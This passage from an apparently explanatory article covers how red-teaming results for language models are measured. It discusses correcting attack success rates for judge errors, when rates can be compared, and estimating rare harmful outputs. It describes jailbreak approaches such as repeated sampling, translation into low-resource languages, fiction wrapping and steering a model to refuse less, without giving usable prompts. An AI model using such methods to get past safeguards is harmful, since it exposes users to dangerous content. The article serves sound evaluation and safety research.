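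That interval assumes the judge's recall is 0.85. If the judge catches only 40% of leaks in this search, the true rate is 2.7%. The company therefore still needs a sample of unflagged answers, but it no longer needs to measure a small false positive rate very precisely.

### The correction in ATTCK-R

*ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde and colleagues, 2026) is one of the few red-teaming papers that try to correct the failure rate for the judge's mistakes. Its automated attacker holds conversations of up to eight turns with the target, and a language model judges each answer as no violation, a violation or a severe violation. The attack success rate averaged 0.706 across the protected target models.

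To check the judge, two PhD students in cybersecurity labelled 279 sampled conversations. These are the results with both kinds of violation combined:

| | People: no violation | People: violation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge: no violation | 142 | 18 |
| Judge: violation | 15 | 104 |

The false positive rate is 15/157, or 0.096, and recall is 104/122, or 0.852. Rahman and colleagues rounded these to more cautious values, a false positive rate of 0.12 and a miss rate of 0.15. They then wrote out the right formula:

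(0.706 − 0.12) / (1 − 0.12 − 0.15)

The published result is about 0.70, with a range of 0.68 to 0.73, but the formula gives 0.586 / 0.73, or 0.80. With unrounded rates, it gives 0.81. The uncertainty in the two error rates alone produces a 95% interval of about 0.74 to 0.87, which is entirely above the published range.

The correction raises the rate here because most attacks apparently succeed, so the judge has many more chances to miss a violation than to wrongly flag one. The judge's recall therefore matters more than its false positive rate, the reverse of the cooking example.

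Replacing 0.70 with 0.81 would be a mistake, though. The students' labels tested whether the judge could recognise any violation, while the ASR counts only severe ones, so error rates from those labels can't be used to correct the ASR. The ASR also counts a conversation as successful if the judge rates any turn severe, which allows several chances for a false alarm. Rahman and colleagues estimate the chance of a false severe verdict at about 0.05 and conclude that about 95% of reported successes are real. If that 0.05 applies to each turn independently, an eight-turn conversation with no violation would be counted as a success 34% of the time.

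The paper also treats ±0.025 as the judge's margin of error and notes that every gap between methods exceeds it. The smallest gap is 0.034, between ATTCK-R and another attacker, X-Teaming. If two equally good attacks both had a true rate of about 0.8, a difference of just over four percentage points in the judge's recall between them would produce that gap. The validation sample can't be used to estimate even the judge's overall recall to within six points. According to an appendix, X-Teaming kept its own GPT-4o verifier, with the scores converted to the three levels, so it isn't clear that the same judge graded both methods.

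Rahman and colleagues call their bounds first-order estimates and acknowledge that the judge's errors may be correlated. They also note that a wrong verdict mid-conversation changes what the attacker does next, and that correcting the final total cannot undo this effect.

### Prediction-powered inference

The Rogan–Gladen correction uses human labels only to measure the judge. If those labels come from a random sample of the answers being evaluated, they are also direct evidence about the failure rate. Prediction-powered inference uses them that way. It starts with the judge's flagged rate on the full set, then subtracts the judge's average error on the sample:

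estimate = flagged rate in full set − (flagged rate in sample − harmful rate in sample)

Say the judge flags 6% of 10,000 answers. People label a random 200 of them and find three harmful, or 1.5%, while the judge flags 14 of the same 200, or 7%. The judge's rate is 5.5 points too high on the sample, so the estimated failure rate is 6% − 5.5% = 0.5%.

That is a big change from the 1.5% that people found, and it comes entirely from the judge flagging 14 answers in the sample instead of the expected 12. A tuned version called PPI++ limits this by giving the judge a weight λ:

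estimate = harmful rate in sample + λ × (flagged rate in full set − flagged rate in sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting λ = 0 ignores the judge. The best λ depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For a judge with a recall of 0.85, a false positive rate of 0.05 and a true failure rate of 1.25%, the best λ is about 0.17, which gives an estimate of 1.3%.

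Both versions require a random sample of the answers being evaluated, but the judge's error rates don't have to match those on another dataset. Using a convenient set of old labels, or a sample that deliberately includes more harmful answers, would bias the result unless the team reweighted the data.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) derive the variance of each method in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. The table applies their formulas to the cooking judge, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and a very large number of answers labelled only by the judge. The figures are approximate 95% margins of error in percentage points.

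| Method | True rate 1.25% | True rate 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±1.5 | ±6.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen | ±3.8 | ±4.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±3.1 | ±3.9 |
| PPI++ | ±1.4 | ±3.7 |

When 30% of answers are harmful, PPI++ with the 200 labels is as accurate as using about 580 labels without the judge. When 1.25% are harmful, it is only as accurate as using about 230, and two of the corrections are less accurate than ignoring the judge. The approximation is rough in the 1.25% column, because 200 answers would contain only two or three harmful ones, but the ranking is clear. A judge can be very good at finding rare failures for people to read but add little to an estimate of their rate.

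### Constrained maximum likelihood

Maximum likelihood estimates the true failure rate, the judge's recall and its false positive rate together, by finding the values that make all the observed labels, from people and from the judge, most probable. Chen and colleagues prove that this method is as accurate as PPI++ when samples are large and labels are yes-or-no.

With few labels, the judge's fitted error rates can be implausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) therefore restricts each rate to a 75% credible interval calculated from the human labels. Given those labels and a neutral starting assumption, the rate has a 75% probability of lying within this interval. If the judge had wrongly flagged ten of 200 harmless answers, the method would only consider false positive rates between roughly 4% and 7%.

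The restriction makes the estimates vary less, but it adds bias if the true error rate lies outside the range. Shen and colleagues analysed the simpler case in which the user fixes the error rates in advance. If the fixed values are wrong, collecting more labels reduces the advantage in variance but does not remove the bias. The restricted method can therefore be more accurate than the unrestricted one when the team has few labels, but less accurate when it has many. Shen and colleagues also show that mistakes about the false positive rate cause most of the bias when failures are rare, as in the cooking example.

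The method assumes the judge's recall and false positive rate are the same for all answers. A stratified version relaxes this assumption by grouping answers by the judge's confidence and estimating the rates separately for each group.

### How the methods compare

Chen and colleagues simulated sets of 2,000 answers with 20, 100 or 200 human labels. The raw flagged rate was badly biased in many settings. Rogan–Gladen removed most of the bias but left a noticeable amount with only 20 labels. Its intervals were also much wider, about ten times as wide as those from PPI++ when the judge was right 60% of the time on both kinds of answer. PPI++ intervals were typically 35% to 55% narrower than those from ordinary prediction-powered inference.

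They repeated the comparison on real data, using two GPT judges to estimate how often people preferred Claude Opus 4's answers to those of three other models. Each set had between 414 and 494 comparisons, and the methods could use the human labels for a tenth of them. These are the average widths of the 90% intervals:

| Method | Interval width, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| PPI++ and maximum likelihood | 27 to 30 |
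| Prediction-powered inference | 35 to 44 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 76 to 96 |

A Rogan–Gladen interval 96 points wide rules out almost no possible failure rates. The judges were poor at this task, with a Youden's J between 0.14 and 0.46, so the method would do better with a good safety judge. Intervals based on the raw judge labels were narrow, but in several cases none of the intervals from 1,000 random splits of the data contained the true value.

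Shen and colleagues measured mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and the truth, which counts both bias and random variation. Their restricted method reduced this error by up to about 9% compared with the other methods that didn't group the answers, which makes the typical error up to about 5% smaller. In a test that estimated how often Alpaca-7B gives unsafe answers, with a Llama model as the judge, the stratified version reduced mean squared error by about 30% when labels were scarce, which makes the typical error about 16% smaller. These gains are worth having if the software is ready, but a modest number of extra human labels would achieve the same.

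Chen and colleagues simulated true rates from 10% to 90%, so their results don't directly cover the rates of 1% or less that matter most after safety training. PPI++ is a sensible default when the failure is common and humans have labeled a random sample of the responses. Rogan–Gladen is still useful when the human-labeled set has a different share of harmful responses from the set being measured, because PPI++ can't use those labels without reweighting.

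### When the judge flags nothing

A judge with low recall can make every correction based on its flags useless. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) reports an example from an agent that takes food and drink orders for a coffee brand in Singapore. An automated gate was supposed to mark conversations that went wrong as failed. It marked none in one batch of 100 test conversations, while people who read them confirmed 23 distinct defects, such as mishandled order confirmations.

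When the judge flags nothing, the Rogan–Gladen numerator is the negative of the false positive rate. If that rate is zero, the corrected failure rate is also zero. If it is 5% and recall is 20%, the corrected failure rate is −33%. No choice of error rates can recover the 23 defects when nothing is flagged.

Most of the problem was in how the developers had connected the gate. It failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, didn't respond or broke a fixed rule, and it never used the language-model judge's quality scores. In a later set of 220 conversations, the judge noted a suspected bug in 125, but none of those notes caused a failure. Running a few known failures through the whole system would have exposed this fault. A red-teaming team that gets zero flags should check that the judge's verdicts reach the report before concluding anything about the target.

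Prediction-powered inference handles this case better. If the judge flags nothing in either the full set or the sample, both flagged rates are zero, so the estimate is the failure rate that people found in the sample. The judge's labels don't improve the estimate, but they don't force it to zero either.

### Reusing one judge's error rates

Measuring a judge's errors for every target model takes a lot of work, so a team may want to measure them once and reuse them. Suppose the cooking company's old assistant leaks in 5% of tests and its new one in 4%. The judge's recall is 0.85 for both, but its false positive rate is 2% on the old assistant and 4% on the new one, because the new one often explains what it is refusing to do.

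| | Old assistant | New assistant |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 5.0% | 4.0% |
| Flagged rate | 6.2% | 7.2% |
| Corrected with the old assistant's error rates | 5.0% | 6.3% |
| Corrected with its own error rates | 5.0% | 4.0% |

The company would conclude that the safer assistant was worse. Collecting more test answers would only make it more confident in that conclusion.

Fiedler (2026) found a reversal like this on real data in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Two language models answered exam questions, and judges marked the answers right or wrong. On biology questions, Mistral Large had a Youden's J of 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's. In a biology comparison that used one set of error rates for both models, the interval for the difference in accuracy lay entirely on the wrong side of zero. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model, and the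 difference between the two J values, before trusting a corrected comparison. Even if the interval for the difference in J includes zero, that isn't enough to justify sharing the error rates, since a small sample could easily miss a real difference.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) use this check to decide when to publish a score. They fit a function that converts a judge's scores into estimates of a more trusted grader's scores. For each new system, they use a small sample of the trusted grader's scores to test whether the converted scores are right on average. If they aren't, evaluators must refit the function for that system or publish no absolute score for it.

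They tried this on five versions of an assistant answering 4,961 prompts. The conversion worked for three of the four new versions but overestimated the scores of the fourth, which was designed to be unhelpful, by 0.31. Because the trusted grader was GPT-5, the study shows that the test can detect a change in the relationship between two automated graders, but not that either grader agrees with people. The same rule would suit red-teaming, where an attack that changes the style of the target's answers could easily make an earlier calibration inaccurate.

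### When two success rates can be compared

According to Chouldechova and colleagues, a comparison of attack success rates is meaningful if two conditions hold. First, both rates must estimate comparable quantities. Defining such a quantity, which they call the estimand, means specifying what counts as success, which harmful goals the test covers, what the attacker may do, and how individual attempts are combined into a result. Second, both measurements must be valid, so that differences in the prompts or the judge's errors aren't mistaken for differences in safety.

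Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of a mismatch from a study that reported an ASR of 0.89 for its own attack on a Llama 2 model, compared with 0.31 for GCG. The new attack sampled 392 answers to each request and kept the one that a scoring model rated highest, while GCG got one answer per request. They compare this to a medical trial that reports two-year survival for a new treatment and three-year survival for the old one.

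They then tested how much of the new attack's success came from extra attempts. They took 100 harmful requests and 49 settings for how the model chooses its words, and sampled 49 answers for each combination. With one answer per request, the success rate stayed at about 0.2 for nearly all the settings. When a request counted as a success if any of its 49 answers succeeded, the rate rose steeply as the settings became more random.

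As in the tests by Freenor and colleagues, the average doesn't show how success is spread across requests. If a fifth of the requests always work and the rest never do, making 49 attempts at each still succeeds on only 20% of them, but if every request works a fifth of the time, it succeeds on nearly all of them. More random settings raised the success rate of many requests from near zero to slightly higher, which was enough for repeated attempts to succeed.

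In another test, they sent 160 requests to Llama 2 7B without any attack and sampled 50 answers to each, using a very random setting. For 83% of the requests, at least one answer counted as harmful. The best of 17 published attacks had reportedly reached 88% on that model with a similar number of attempts, and most of the others were below 60%. The judges weren't identical, so the 83% and 88% can't be compared exactly. The 83% also overstates the danger, because many of the requests weren't clearly harmful and 31% of the 160 had reportedly succeeded on a single unmodified attempt. The result is still a strong reason to include plain repetition as a baseline whenever an attack gets many attempts.

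*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* reports a clear failure of each condition. On the Vicuna model, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in layers of fiction by 32 percentage points, but the rewriting attack could use up to 25 answers per request and the fiction attack only one. When the researchers limited both to five answers, the rewriting attack fell 50 points behind. That change also cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one, so the number of answers may not explain the whole reversal.

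Measurement failed for an attack that translates requests into languages with little training data, such as Zulu. The attack ranked first of eight when success was measured by a check for refusal phrases, with an average attack success rate of 96.0%, but last when a Qwen3 judge was used, with 2.7%. In 31 of 50 selected answers from Vicuna, the model had only translated the request back into English, so the answer contained neither a refusal nor any help.

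Using the same judge for both systems doesn't guarantee a valid comparison, even if the judge is equally accurate on both. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each fail half the time and the judge is 80% accurate on both, yet the expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46. This would happen if the judge had a recall of 0.90 and a false positive rate of 0.30 on one system, but 0.76 and 0.16 on the other. Applying the Rogan–Gladen correction with each system's own rates gives 0.50 for both.

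A correction also has to match the way the team counts success. The team can use the judge's error rates on single answers to correct the share of answers that are harmful, but not to directly correct the share of requests broken within 50 attempts, because false alarms accumulate over the attempts. To correct the share of broken requests, people need to label whole sets of attempts and record whether any answer in each set was really harmful.

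### Noise from the rest of the pipeline

Even a perfect judge would leave other sources of error. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2025) traces them from the choice of prompts to the final verdict. Common jailbreak datasets contain only 100 to 500 prompts, and some studies use as few as 40. If an attack succeeds on 75 of 150 prompts, the 95% interval for its success rate runs from 41.7% to 58.3%. If two attacks with success rates near 50% are each tested on a separate set of 150 prompts, their rates must differ by about 11 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation. The difference needed is usually smaller when both are tested on the same prompts.

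Small differences in software can matter just as much. Beyer and colleagues ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat template, filter for unusable characters and numerical precision. The ASR ranged from 71% to 85%, and fell to 47% when they left out the system message. In a separate test on Llama 2, mishandling an invisible whitespace character reduced the ASR by 28%.

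Beyer and colleagues also compared HarmBench's classifier with a StrongREJECT judge on more than five million answers. The attack success rates from the two judges differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% for particular target models, even though the four models in one comparison were all derived from the same Mistral model. The comparison doesn't establish which judge was right. They recommend having people check about 100 answers for each new attack or defence.

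Some of this uncertainty is easy to include in an interval. Fiedler uses the bootstrap, which repeats the calculation many times on random resamples of both the test answers and the human labels. When Fiedler compares two models, each resample uses the same questions for both. A red-teaming team should resample whole requests, because 50 answers to one request carry much less information than answers to 50 different requests. The bootstrap can't show how the result would change with another conversation template, so the team has to keep such settings the same across the systems it compares, or rerun part of the test with different ones.

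Beyer and colleagues also present the case for small datasets. Attacks are expensive to run, small tests let academic groups try more ideas, and a large enough effect will show up even with 50 prompts. The last point is true of sampling error, but it doesn't help with a judge that makes a different kind of mistake on each attack, as the 93-point gap between the two verdicts on translated requests shows.

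## Estimating failures too rare to appear in testing

An assistant that never leaks in testing can still leak in use, because it will answer far more questions in use than in testing. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that volume, a failure that occurs on average once in a million messages would happen about 2,500 times a day.

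### What zero finds show

If each answer has probability p of being a leak, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

Suppose the cooking company asks its assistant 10,000 randomly chosen customer questions and finds no leaks. The leak rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, which would be 300 leaks a day if customers ask a million questions a day.

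That bound assumes that the judge catches every leak. If its recall is r, it catches a leak with probability r × p per answer, so the bound becomes 3/(rn). The earlier audit estimated the judge's recall at 65%, but it could be as low as 34%. The bound rises from 0.03% to 0.046% at 65% recall and to 0.088% at 34%, and the company should report 0.088%.

Showing that a failure is very rare requires a very large test. To rule out a leak rate above one in a million, the company would need three million answers without a leak, even if its judge caught every leak. A judge with a false positive rate of 0.1% would wrongly flag about 3,000 of those answers, and people would have to read and clear them all before the company could report zero leaks.

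The answers must also be independent. If the company asks 200 questions 50 times each, it gets 10,000 answers, but answers to the same question are not independent. Suppose 1% of customer questions produce the recipe every time. The company has a 13% chance of including none of those questions in its 200, and it would then report a bound of 0.03% when the true rate is 1%. Counting questions instead of answers gives a bound of 3/200, or 1.5%.

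An adversarial search breaks the assumption of random sampling because the attacker chooses each input based on the results of earlier ones. A set of 10,000 failed attacks might include 9,000 variations on one request and none that ask for a translation. It is not a random sample of customers' questions, or of the attacks that somebody else might try. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) note in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that optimising for a failure can find failures too rare ever to come up in practice, and can miss common ones by searching in the wrong place.

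The 3/n bound applies if the team stops training the attacker and has it write 10,000 independent attacks. If none succeed, the upper bound on that attacker's success rate is 3/10,000, or 0.03%, but a different attacker could still succeed every time.

### Forecasting from the ten worst queries

A test with no finds is more informative if the team also measures how close each question came to producing one. One question might have an elicitation probability of 0.1% and another of one in a billion, although neither leaked when the company asked it once. Jones and colleagues use the highest of these probabilities to forecast the worst query in a much larger deployment:

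1. Draw m test queries at random from the same distribution as the deployment queries, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores. For each one, find the share S of test queries that score at least as high. This is 1/m for the highest and 10/m for the tenth.
4. Fit a straight line, log S = aψ + b, through the ten points by least squares.
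5. For a deployment of n queries, set S to 1/n, read the score off the line and convert it back with p = exp(−exp(−ψ)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, which studies the largest values in big samples. For many distributions, the distribution of the largest value approaches one of three standard forms as the sample grows. One of them, the Gumbel distribution, has an upper tail in which log S falls in a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues give an informal reason to expect this form and then check it against data.

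Suppose the cooking company tests 1,000 questions and finds that the highest elicitation probability is 0.1% and the tenth highest is 0.01%. To keep the arithmetic short, the line here goes through only those two points.

| Number of queries | Score of the worst query | Its elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (tenth highest of 1,000) | −2.22 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 (highest of 1,000) | −1.93 | 0.1% |
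| 10,000 (forecast) | −1.64 | 0.56% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | −1.36 | 2.1% |

No test question leaked more than once in 1,000 tries, but among 100,000 questions the company should expect one that leaks about one time in 50.

The same line can forecast how many queries will have a probability of a harmful answer above a chosen threshold. It can also forecast the chance of at least one harmful answer if the model answers each query once, which can be high even when the probability for each query is low.

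Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance. The researchers based each forecast on 100 to 1,000 of these queries and compared it with the worst query among another 10,000 to 90,000. They tested two Claude models and the corresponding base models, which had no safety training. As a baseline, they fitted a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten.

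| | Ten highest scores | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The main method came within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. If that figure and the average error in powers of ten cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by more than three powers of ten on average. Most of these misses probably involved very small probabilities, since the forecasts differed from the true values by less than two percentage points on average. Increasing the number of test queries from 100 to 1,000 reduced the average error from about 2.0 powers of ten to 1.3.

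The forecasts can also help a team choose an attacker. Jones and colleagues used them to decide whether to spend a fixed budget on a cheaper model or a better one for writing queries. Their choices were correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was usually better. When the true results differed by more than a factor of 100, their choices were correct 79% of the time.

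The method fits a line to only ten points, so another sample of test queries can give quite a different line, and a small test may not reach the part of the distribution where the relationship is linear. The method also gives no uncertainty ranges for its forecasts. The largest deployments in the study were at most 1,000 times the size of the test, far short of the billions of queries that a popular model receives. Jones and colleagues also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, whereas real attackers change their queries when the old ones fail.

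Most of the experiments measured harmful answers indirectly, using the probability that the model would write one particular sentence. This takes a single pass through the model but misses every other way of giving the same information. A smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku sampled at least 100 answers per query and counted those that contained a keyword. Its average error was only 0.17 powers of ten for deployments of up to 10,000 queries. But a keyword can appear in a warning or a wrong answer, and the study doesn't report how often that happened.

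### Importance sampling

Measuring small elicitation probabilities by repeated sampling is slow, because a leak with a probability of one in 10,000 appears on average once in 10,000 answers. Importance sampling takes the answers from an altered model that leaks more often, then gives each one a weight that corrects for the alteration:

estimate = (1/k) × Σ h(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ) / q(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to x_k are answers from the altered model, and h is the judge's label, 1 or 0. p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the original and altered models, respectively, would write the answer x. The estimate is right on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful answer that the original can. The team needs the token probabilities from both models, so outsiders can usually do this only with open models.

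Suppose the cooking assistant can leak in response to a certain question only by producing one of two exact texts, one in English and one in French. Their total probability is 0.0001. The table compares two altered models.

| Leak | Original | Altered model A | Weight | Altered model B | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.00002 | 0.1 | 0.0002 | 0.5 | 0.00004 |
| French | 0.00008 | 0.4 | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 8 |

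In 100 answers from model A, about 50 will be leaks, each with a weight of 0.0002. The estimate is 50 × 0.0002 / 100 = 0.0001, which is correct, and it took 100 answers instead of many thousands.

Model B leaks just as often but almost always in English. A typical run of 100 answers contains about 50 English leaks and no French ones, which gives an estimate of 0.00002, five times too low. About one run in 1,000 includes a French leak, whose weight of 8 raises the estimate to 0.08, which is 800 times too high. The average over all runs is exactly right because these rare overestimates offset the underestimates in nearly all the other runs.

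Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error into these two sources:

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − s)/s + D/s] / N

N is the number of answers, s is the share of the altered model's answers that show the failure, and D measures how unevenly the alteration raised the probabilities of the different ways to fail. For model A, s is 0.5 and D is 0, so 100 answers give a relative standard error of 10%. For model B, D is about 32,000 and the standard error is 25 times the quantity being estimated.

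A team that saw only a run from model B would find 50 leaks with equal weights and might think the estimate was very good. Yang and colleagues caution that weights from a finite sample can't show whether the altered model covers every way of failing.

### Estimates for harmful requests

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, applied importance sampling to harmful answers from five open models. They first used direct sampling to show that rare harm exists, sending 313 harmful requests without any jailbreak and scoring the answers with StrongREJECT's trained judge.

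| Model | Harmful answer when the model answers once, without randomness | At least one in 10,000 random samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

As with Best-of-N, false flags accumulate over many samples, and a false positive rate of one in 10,000 could by itself cause 63% of requests to be flagged. The Olmo result limits this explanation somewhat, because if the judge had the same false positive rate on every request, that rate could be at most about one in 50,000 on Olmo's answers. But judges can do worse on other models' answers, and Biroli's audit found false positives concentrated on certain requests. Without human labels, nobody can tell how much of the 74% for Llama 3.1 8B comes from false positives.

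Angell and colleagues built the altered model by adjusting the target's internal activations so that it refused less often. A stronger adjustment produces more harmful answers but also moves the model further from the original, which makes the weights less even. They therefore tried different strengths, mixed the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and in some versions returned to the original model partway through the answer. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one combination for each target.

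The resulting estimates matched those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of about one in 10,000. The evidence is weakest at these low probabilities, because such a request produces on average one flag in the 10,000 direct samples, and a single flag has a 95% interval from about 0.0003% to 0.056%. The comparison also left out requests with no flags, so it can't show how accurate the method is for much rarer failures. Both estimates used the same judge, so their agreement doesn't show whether the labels were right.

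Angell and colleagues also had Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways without trying to make them more effective. Some rewordings changed the estimated probability by several powers of ten. When they sampled 100 answers to each of 100 original requests, Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the requests. When they used the wording of each request with the highest estimate, this rose to 61%. An accurate estimate for one prompt can therefore be a poor guide to how the model responds when thousands of people ask for the same thing in their own words.

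The estimates for many prompts can be used to make a forecast like the one by Jones and colleagues. Angell and colleagues used 30% of the rewordings to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This was a fairly easy test because the unseen set was only about twice as large and a random split puts rewordings of the same request on both sides.

### Events as rare as one in a billion

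Yang and colleagues estimated much rarer failures by training the altered model. Their method changes the original model's weights to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Training doesn't need any examples of the failure, but it needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to one.

Tests of the method covered more than 300 events, some with probabilities near one in a billion, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2. In the main test, the event was the appearance of a chosen token in a text of 10 to 50 tokens. Estimating a probability of one in a billion to within 10% by direct sampling would take about 100 billion answers. For GPT-2 Small events rarer than one in ten million, estimates from 128 samples each were within a factor of about 15 of the true probability 95% of the time.

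That figure leaves out training, which used 38,400 texts for each event. Even with training included, the method was at least 800 times as efficient as direct sampling for single-token events with probabilities between one in 100 million and one in ten million. The gains were smaller when the text had to contain three chosen words in a given order. At a probability of about one in 800,000, the method was 35 times as efficient. At one in 10,000, it took more compute than direct sampling, so direct sampling is the better first choice for failures expected to be that common.

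Yang and colleagues chose these exactly defined events so that they could calculate the true probabilities. They note that checking estimates this small would take too much computing if a language model had to judge whether each output counted as the event. Their results show that the sampling can work for probabilities of one in a billion, but harms that need a judge may be much harder to estimate.

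Liu and colleagues sample from the original model instead of the altered one. They pause it partway through its answers, copy the beginnings that look likely to end in a failure, and drop some of the others. Suppose 100 answers are under way, each with a weight of 0.01, and two have begun "Of course" while 98 have begun as refusals. The method might continue 50 answers from each group, with the first 50 sharing a total weight of 0.02 and the other 50 sharing 0.98. If ten from the first group and none from the second end with the recipe, the estimate is 10 × 0.02/50 = 0.4%.

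Liu and colleagues prove that these estimates are right on average no matter how the method groups the answers. They also point out that a team can reuse the same answers if the definition of the event changes, while a model altered for the old definition may rarely produce the answers that now matter. Reusing answers would help a company that revises its rule after reading disputed cases.

### Deciding which estimate is best

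Estimates of a rare event's probability can be wrong by factors of thousands, so the choice of error measure affects which method looks best. If the true probability is one in a million and a method estimates zero, the squared error is tiny but the error on a logarithmic scale is infinite.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the team decide how much worse it is to underestimate a risk than to overestimate it. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the loss is

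∫ from q to p of (t − q) × (t + ε)^(−α) dt

The small constant ε keeps the loss finite. The loss penalizes a guess ten times too low about as much as one ten times too high when α = 1.5, and nearly five times as much when α = 2. A further weight puts events of different rarity on a comparable scale.

Researchers compared methods for estimating how often a random input makes a small model predict a particular token, with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched through possible inputs often found none that produced the token and returned an estimate of zero. When overestimates and underestimates were penalized roughly equally, the researchers' new method did best on two of the three models and about tied on the third. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, an older method did best, mainly because its estimates tended to be too high.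 For the cooking company, that bias might be acceptable in a safety check, but it would waste money if every high estimate led to weeks of repair work.

The reference values were also uncertain. Parulekar and Liu used values from about 4.3 billion random inputs, which would include only about four examples of a one-in-a-billion event. For an event that rare, the standard error is nearly half the value. The models had between one and four layers, so the ranking of methods may differ for large ones.

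### What wrong labels do to a tail estimate

None of these sampling methods can remove a judge's false positives. If the assistant leaks once in a million answers and the judge wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones, a better sampling method only converges faster on the wrong rate, 0.1001%. To use the Rogan–Gladen correction, the company would have to know the false positive rate to within about one in a million, which would take roughly four billion labelled harmless answers.

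False positives can raise or lower a forecast made from the ten highest scores. In the earlier example, the tenth-highest and highest elicitation probabilities were 0.01% and 0.1%. With this judge, the company would measure 0.11% and 0.20%, even with unlimited samples. Both measurements are too high, but the line through them rises more slowly, so the forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries drops from 2.1% to 0.57%.

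The forecast can also be far too high. Suppose the assistant never leaks, and the company samples 100 answers to each of 1,000 questions. The judge will wrongly flag about 100 of the 100,000 answers. About five questions will get two flags by chance, for an apparent elicitation probability of 2%, and many others will get one. A line through five questions at 2% and five at 1% forecasts that the worst of 100,000 questions will elicit a leak 18% of the time. Reading the flagged answers would show that none is a leak.

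In importance sampling, a single false positive can dominate the estimate. Altered model A leaks half the time and refuses half the time, while the original refuses 99.99% of the time. A typical refusal therefore has a weight of about 2, which is 10,000 times the weight of a leak. In a run of 500 answers, 250 correctly flagged leaks give the right estimate of 0.01%. If the judge also flags one refusal by mistake, that refusal adds 2/500, or 0.4%, and raises the estimate to 0.41%.

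With a false positive rate of 0.1%, about 22% of such runs would include at least one wrongly flagged refusal. The other 78% would look fine, so a team that does only one run could easily miss the problem. Liu and colleagues' method has the same weakness. In the example with 100 unfinished answers, one wrongly flagged refusal would raise the estimate from 0.4% to 2.4%.

The studies mostly leave this problem open.

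| Study | What counted as the event | Did it measure labelling errors? |
|---|---|---|
| Jones and colleagues | A fixed sentence, or a keyword in the answer | No |
| Angell and colleagues | A judge's score above a cutoff | No, but it lists judge error as a limitation |
| Yang and colleagues | Chosen tokens, or a simple classifier's score | Not needed, because the rule defines the event |
| Parulekar and Liu | An exact next token | Not needed, for the same reason |

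Liu and colleagues define the rare event as a score above a threshold, where the score usually comes from a learned evaluator. Their proof covers the probability of getting such a score, which equals the probability of harm only if the evaluator makes no mistakes.

Weights make the flagged answers easier to audit. In the run with one false positive, that refusal accounts for about 98% of the estimate, so anyone reading the flagged answers from the highest weight down would find it immediately. If half of the 250 flags with small weights were wrong, the estimate would be off by only a factor of two, and checking a random sample of 50 would be enough to notice.

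Missed harm is harder to deal with. The judge might have passed an answer that looks like a refusal but includes the recipe further down, and that answer could also have a weight near 2. Reading all 250 unflagged refusals and finding no leaks would only rule out a missed-leak rate above about 1.2% among such answers, while the company is trying to measure a leak rate of 0.01%.

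## Deciding on release from this evidence

The cooking company now has confirmed leaks, flagged answers that nobody has read, an estimated leak rate with a wide interval, and a rough forecast of the model's rarest failures. Whether this evidence is enough depends on what the company wants to claim.

### Three claims a report can make

One confirmed example is enough to show that the assistant can leak the recipe, no matter how many attempts the search made or how much harm the judge missed.

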